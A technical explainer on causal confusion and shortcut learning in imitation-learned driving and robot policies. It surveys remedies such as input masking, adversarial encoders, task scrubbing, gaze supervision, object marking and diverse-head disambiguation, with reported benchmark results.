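When engineers have only their original training data, they can still change the learner by restricting what it sees or by making some rules easier to learn than others. To choose the right change, they need information that isn't in the data. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training photographs labeled by activity, where each activity appears in only one kind of place, such as climbing on rock. With the same photographs and labels, the task could just as well be to recognize the places.

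### Hiding an input

Masking the dashboard removes the light rule from the set of rules the learner can choose. The rule's prior probability becomes zero, so its 1,980-bit advantage no longer matters. Masking relies on the engineers' judgment that the driver doesn't need the dashboard, which may be wrong because the dashboard also shows the car's speed.

To discourage a policy from copying the last action, designers can hide the earlier frames. But those frames also show how fast things are moving, and most of the simulated robots described earlier did worse without them. Dropout is a milder option that hides the suspect input at random during training, so the policy can't depend on it completely. When Wen and colleagues applied dropout to the earlier frame, the average reward fell in five of six tasks. They note that dropout had originally worked where the misleading information was in a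 single input. In their tasks, that information was mixed with the velocities, so hiding one hid the other.

### Removing only the excess information

Wen and colleagues' own remedy keeps the earlier frame but filters the information the policy gets from it. An encoder turns the frames into a list of numbers, *e*<sub>t</sub>, and a decoder turns that list into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from *e*<sub>t</sub>, while the encoder is trained to prevent this.

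In this simple form, the method removes too much information. With one three-second stop per thousand frames, specifying whether the driver brakes takes an average of 0.194 bits per frame, but only 0.018 bits if the previous action is known. An encoding with no information about the previous action can therefore carry at most 0.018 bits about the current action, less than a tenth of what is needed to specify it.

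Wen and colleagues solve this by also showing the adversary the current action, *a*<sub>t</sub>. The encoder then maximizes

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the current action is known. An encoding that contains only the correct current action incurs no penalty, because the adversary already has that information. An encoding that contains the previous action does, because it helps the adversary on the frames where the driver switches.

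The full training objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\big] + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\big]$$

where *E* is the encoder, *F* the decoder, *D* the adversary and 𝓛 the prediction error. The encoder adds noise to its output, and μ<sub>t</sub> is the output before the noise. The middle term is an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information that passes from the encoder to the decoder.

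| Task | Ordinary cloning, two frames | Dropout on the earlier frame | Adversary that doesn't see *a*<sub>t</sub> | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 830 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

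Showing the adversary the current action made a large difference in Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The method also makes the policy fit the demonstrations less closely. In Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck raised the held-out prediction error more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but the reward rose from 293 to 683.

The bottleneck without the adversary also raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. Like a simplicity prior, it favors short descriptions, but it measures the information in the encoding rather than the length of the rule. The light and the obstacle each take one bit to report, so the bottleneck doesn't favor either, but it discourages the encoder from passing on both.

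The remedy works only if engineers know that the previous action is the misleading variable. It also did not match expert help in Walker2d, where DAgger scored 2,170 with 1,000 expert queries and the full method scored 1,296. Wen and colleagues report that their gains on tasks with camera images were not yet significant.

### Scrubbing visual cues from robot policies

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. If each task in the training data has its own viewpoint or background, the model can identify the task without using the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called task scrubbing.

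During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the model's visual features. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the visual part of the model, so the visual features change to make the task harder to recognize. Engineers supply the knowledge that the task should come from the instruction, and they also have to label every demonstration with its task.

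In one simulation, the researchers trained each model on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Without scrubbing, the model π<sub>0</sub> attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of trials and never completed the requested one. With scrubbing, it never attempted the wrong task and completed the right one in 48% of trials. Scrubbing hardly changed its success on the original pairings. On a physical robot, when the cup color and background no longer matched the instruction, one model's success rate was 0% without scrubbing and 100% with it, although the researchers trained only one policy per condition.

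The method was less reliable with the newer model π<sub>0.5</sub>. In one of three training runs, the model still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

Scrubbing does not erase the cue, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features after training. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the features kept shifting during training, so the instruction became the more dependable signal. In the terms used earlier, the cue is still predictive but less available. Directly reducing attention to the image worked less well. It increased the instruction's influence in every model they tested, but π<sub>0</sub> still followed the viewpoint in 68% of trials.

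The strength of the scrubbing also has to suit each model and task. The researchers chose it using trials in which the cue and the instruction conflicted, which contain the information that the training data lack. They say that choosing the strength from the original pairings alone is still an open problem.

### Using the expert's gaze

An expert's gaze can indicate what matters without extra questions. *GABRIL* records where people look while they play Atari games or drive in a simulator. For each frame, it creates a map with bright spots where the person looked and fainter spots where they looked in nearby frames. It uses both earlier and later frames because people remember what they have just seen and often look at something shortly before it matters.

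The training loss then combines the usual error in predicting actions with the difference between the gaze map and the activity in the network's last image-processing layer. The network needs no gaze data after training. The method assumes that changing an irrelevant variable would not change where the expert looks. Even when this is true, the gaze map can mark an irrelevant object that is close to a relevant one. If the brake light is beside the speedometer, the gaze map of a driver who checks the speed also marks the light.

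The researchers tested 15 Atari games, both with normal screens and with the previous action shown on the screen. Gaze training raised scores over ordinary cloning by an average of 13% on the normal screens and 27% on the altered ones, compared with 5% and 13% for the best of the other methods that added a gaze term to the loss. In the driving simulator, gaze training improved on cloning by about 8% on both familiar and new routes. In the two games where the researchers varied the amount of gaze data, a fifth of it was enough for reasonable results.

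Gaze training reduced the harm from showing the previous action but usually did not remove it. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the previous action on screen scored lower than ordinary cloning without it. The researchers say their method is not designed for policies that infer the previous action from a sequence of frames, because a gaze map shows where to look but not which moment matters.

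### Marking the objects that matter

Teachers can also state what matters. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Let *c* and *b* be the distances of the cup and the bowl from their usual positions, with *c* = *b* in every demonstration. The arm should move by *c*, but every rule of the form

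$$\text{movement} = w\,c + (1-w)\,b$$

fits perfectly. The rule with the smallest weights has *w* = 1/2. If someone moves only the bowl by 20 centimeters, the arm misses the cup by 10. Dai and colleagues say that any correlation between inputs causes this ambiguity, but it requires an exact linear relation. With a weaker correlation, error-free demonstrations would still determine *w*.

In their method, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and names objects aloud during the demonstration. Training has two phases:

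1. A vision program finds the marked and named objects, and the researchers black out the rest of each image. A policy learns from these images, and some of its internal features have to match the markers' positions.
2. A second encoder learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or spoken hints afterward.

The original ambiguity can return in the second phase, because the second encoder sees the bowl again and could use it to estimate the cup's position if the bowl is always beside the cup. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk with "play data," extra images of new arrangements with the relevant objects marked but no demonstrated actions. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from these extra images, which break the correlation.

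In a simulated task, robots trained with 120 demonstrations had to pick up a block from a part of the table where it had never been during training. The new method almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. In that time, they gave about eleven ordinary demonstrations or about nine with hints. With equal teaching time, policies trained with hints succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained without them. The study was small, and eight of the ten people had worked with robots before.

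### Keeping several rules and choosing later

When nobody knows in advance which input is misleading, engineers can train several models that fit the data in different ways and choose among them later. Changing the random seed is not enough to make the models differ in this way. Teney and colleagues made images from four smaller pictures, each of which identified the class. In each experiment, all 32 ordinary networks relied only on the picture of a handwritten digit.

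The researchers then trained 32 networks together with a penalty on the similarity of their input gradients. An input gradient shows how a small change in each part of the image affects a network's output. In the car example, a network that uses the light has a gradient concentrated on the dashboard, while one that uses obstacles has a gradient concentrated on the road. For each of the four pictures, every set of 32 trained with the penalty included networks that used it. Gains on more realistic images were modest. On the activity photographs, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1% for the best network, which the researchers selected using test results.

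Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, add a way to choose. They train one network with several outputs, called heads, which must all fit the labeled data. On unlabeled data from the new conditions, training minimizes mutual information between the heads' predictions. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would still depend on the same feature.

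In the car example, when the light responds within the same frame, four rules fit the recordings:

| Frame | Obstacle rule | Light rule | Brake only if both | Brake if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, light on (recorded) | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| No obstacle, light off (recorded) | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| No obstacle, light on (unlabeled) | Drive on | Brake | Drive on | Brake |
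| Obstacle, light off (unlabeled) | Brake | Drive on | Drive on | Brake |

Suppose the engineers also have unlabeled frames in which all four combinations are equally common. On those frames, the obstacle rule and the light rule share no mutual information. The last two rules in the table share 0.12 bits, and every other pair shares 0.31. Two heads trained this way should therefore learn the obstacle rule and the light rule. The engineers then ask the driver about one frame where the heads disagree, such as an empty road with the light on. The driver would drive on, so the engineers keep the obstacle rule.

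One label is enough because Lee and colleagues ignore the prior in this last step, treating the heads as equally plausible and keeping the more accurate one. An ideal Bayesian learner would still favor the light rule by 2<sup>1980</sup> to 1. If each rule allowed a 1% chance of error, that learner would need about 300 such labels to change its choice.

They tested this on photographs of birds, with every waterbird over water and every landbird over land in the training set. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that was hardest. With 16 labels, their method scored 82.4%, while choosing between two ordinary networks in the same way scored 36.0%. With four labels, it did better than two other methods that used 128. In a test with joined images of digits and objects, one label was enough to identify the better head.

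The unlabeled data have to include cases where the two features predict different outputs. In ordinary driving, the obstacle rule and the light rule would agree on almost every frame, so minimizing mutual information would push the heads away from learning that pair of rules. Frames from a cloned policy's failed drives would be more useful. The method can also do worse than others when the shortcut already fails on some training examples. On a standard face dataset, it scored 55.0% on the hardest group, compared with 81.1% for JTT, the reweighting method described earlier, when the researchers tuned both with group labels.

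The outcome also depends on which rules the heads learn. If they had learned the light rule and "brake only if both," the same label would have selected the second rule, which does not brake for an obstacle when there is no light. With *k* kinds of unrecorded frames, 2<sup>k</sup> rules fit the recordings, which is far too many to train when *k* is large. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves that even having as many diverse hypotheses as there are unlabeled examples does not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. The learner still needs a bias that makes the right rule one of the few it learns. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar method, with the same limit, that trains models to agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

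### Pretraining as a new description language

Features that a network has already learned from other data shorten the rules that use them. A pretrained object detector could shorten the causal rule to 15 bits, compared with 20 for the light rule. But if pretraining also provides a feature for lit warning lamps, the light rule might fall to 10 bits and again be the shorter of the two.

That lead would be 5 bits instead of 1,980. If the rules disagree on 2% of frames, the data would overcome it after about 36 frames instead of 14,000. If they never disagree, the light rule would still be favored 32 to 1.

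Researchers can measure how easy a feature is to extract after pretraining. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes a method that trains a small classifier on a network's internal activity and counts the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports such measurements for the language model GPT-2. The shortcut took about a fifth as many bits as the intended feature in one sentiment task and more than five times as many in another. Pretraining can therefore make either feature easier to extract, depending on the task.

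Gerigk and colleagues found the same in robots. They gave one robot model, SmolVLA, several pretrained vision-language networks and trained each version on the same demonstrations. The versions varied widely in how often they followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction. The network with the best average benchmark score produced a policy that often took this shortcut, so general ability was a poor guide to which policies would avoid it.

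Pretraining on robot actions also affected whether SmolVLA followed the background. In a simulation where the background color matched the task during training, SmolVLA never followed the background when the researchers swapped the colors. When they reset the part that produces actions to random weights before training, it followed the background every time. But the pretrained version completed only 5% of the swapped tasks, and π<sub>0</sub>, which also had action pretraining, followed the background in every trial.

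Engineers can also design pretraining to make a particular shortcut harder to use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 158,000 recorded robot runs and alters the viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. A task encoder learns to give similar codes to different versions of the same clip, while a separate domain encoder does this for different clips with the same alterations. Another loss discourages correlations between the two kinds of code.

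The robot policy then learns to predict the task code of the next few frames and uses that prediction to choose its actions. After training, it needs only the current image and the instruction. The researchers tested policies on tasks whose usual viewpoints they had swapped:

| Policy | Success | Reliance on the shortcut (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts ordinary video codes | 0 | 0.65 |
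| Predicts task codes | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Predicts task codes, with domain information also discouraged in the current features | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Predicting the future did not help much when the codes still contained the viewpoint, because the viewpoint helps predict the next frames. The two middle policies had the same architecture and the same altered training data, so the difference between them comes from what they predicted.

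On a physical robot, the full method followed instructions in 80.2% of swapped trials, compared with 29.7% for ordinary cloning. A version that predicted the current task code instead of a future one reached 83.3%, and neither version followed the shortcut, so removing the viewpoint from the codes was enough to prevent this failure. Predicting a future code did improve average success under other changes to the scene.

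The engineers use their knowledge to choose the list of alterations, which defines what the policy should ignore. Kim and colleagues point out that a background may be irrelevant in one task and essential in another. They also note that the method does not address shortcuts missing from the list, such as an object's starting position or the wording of the instructions.
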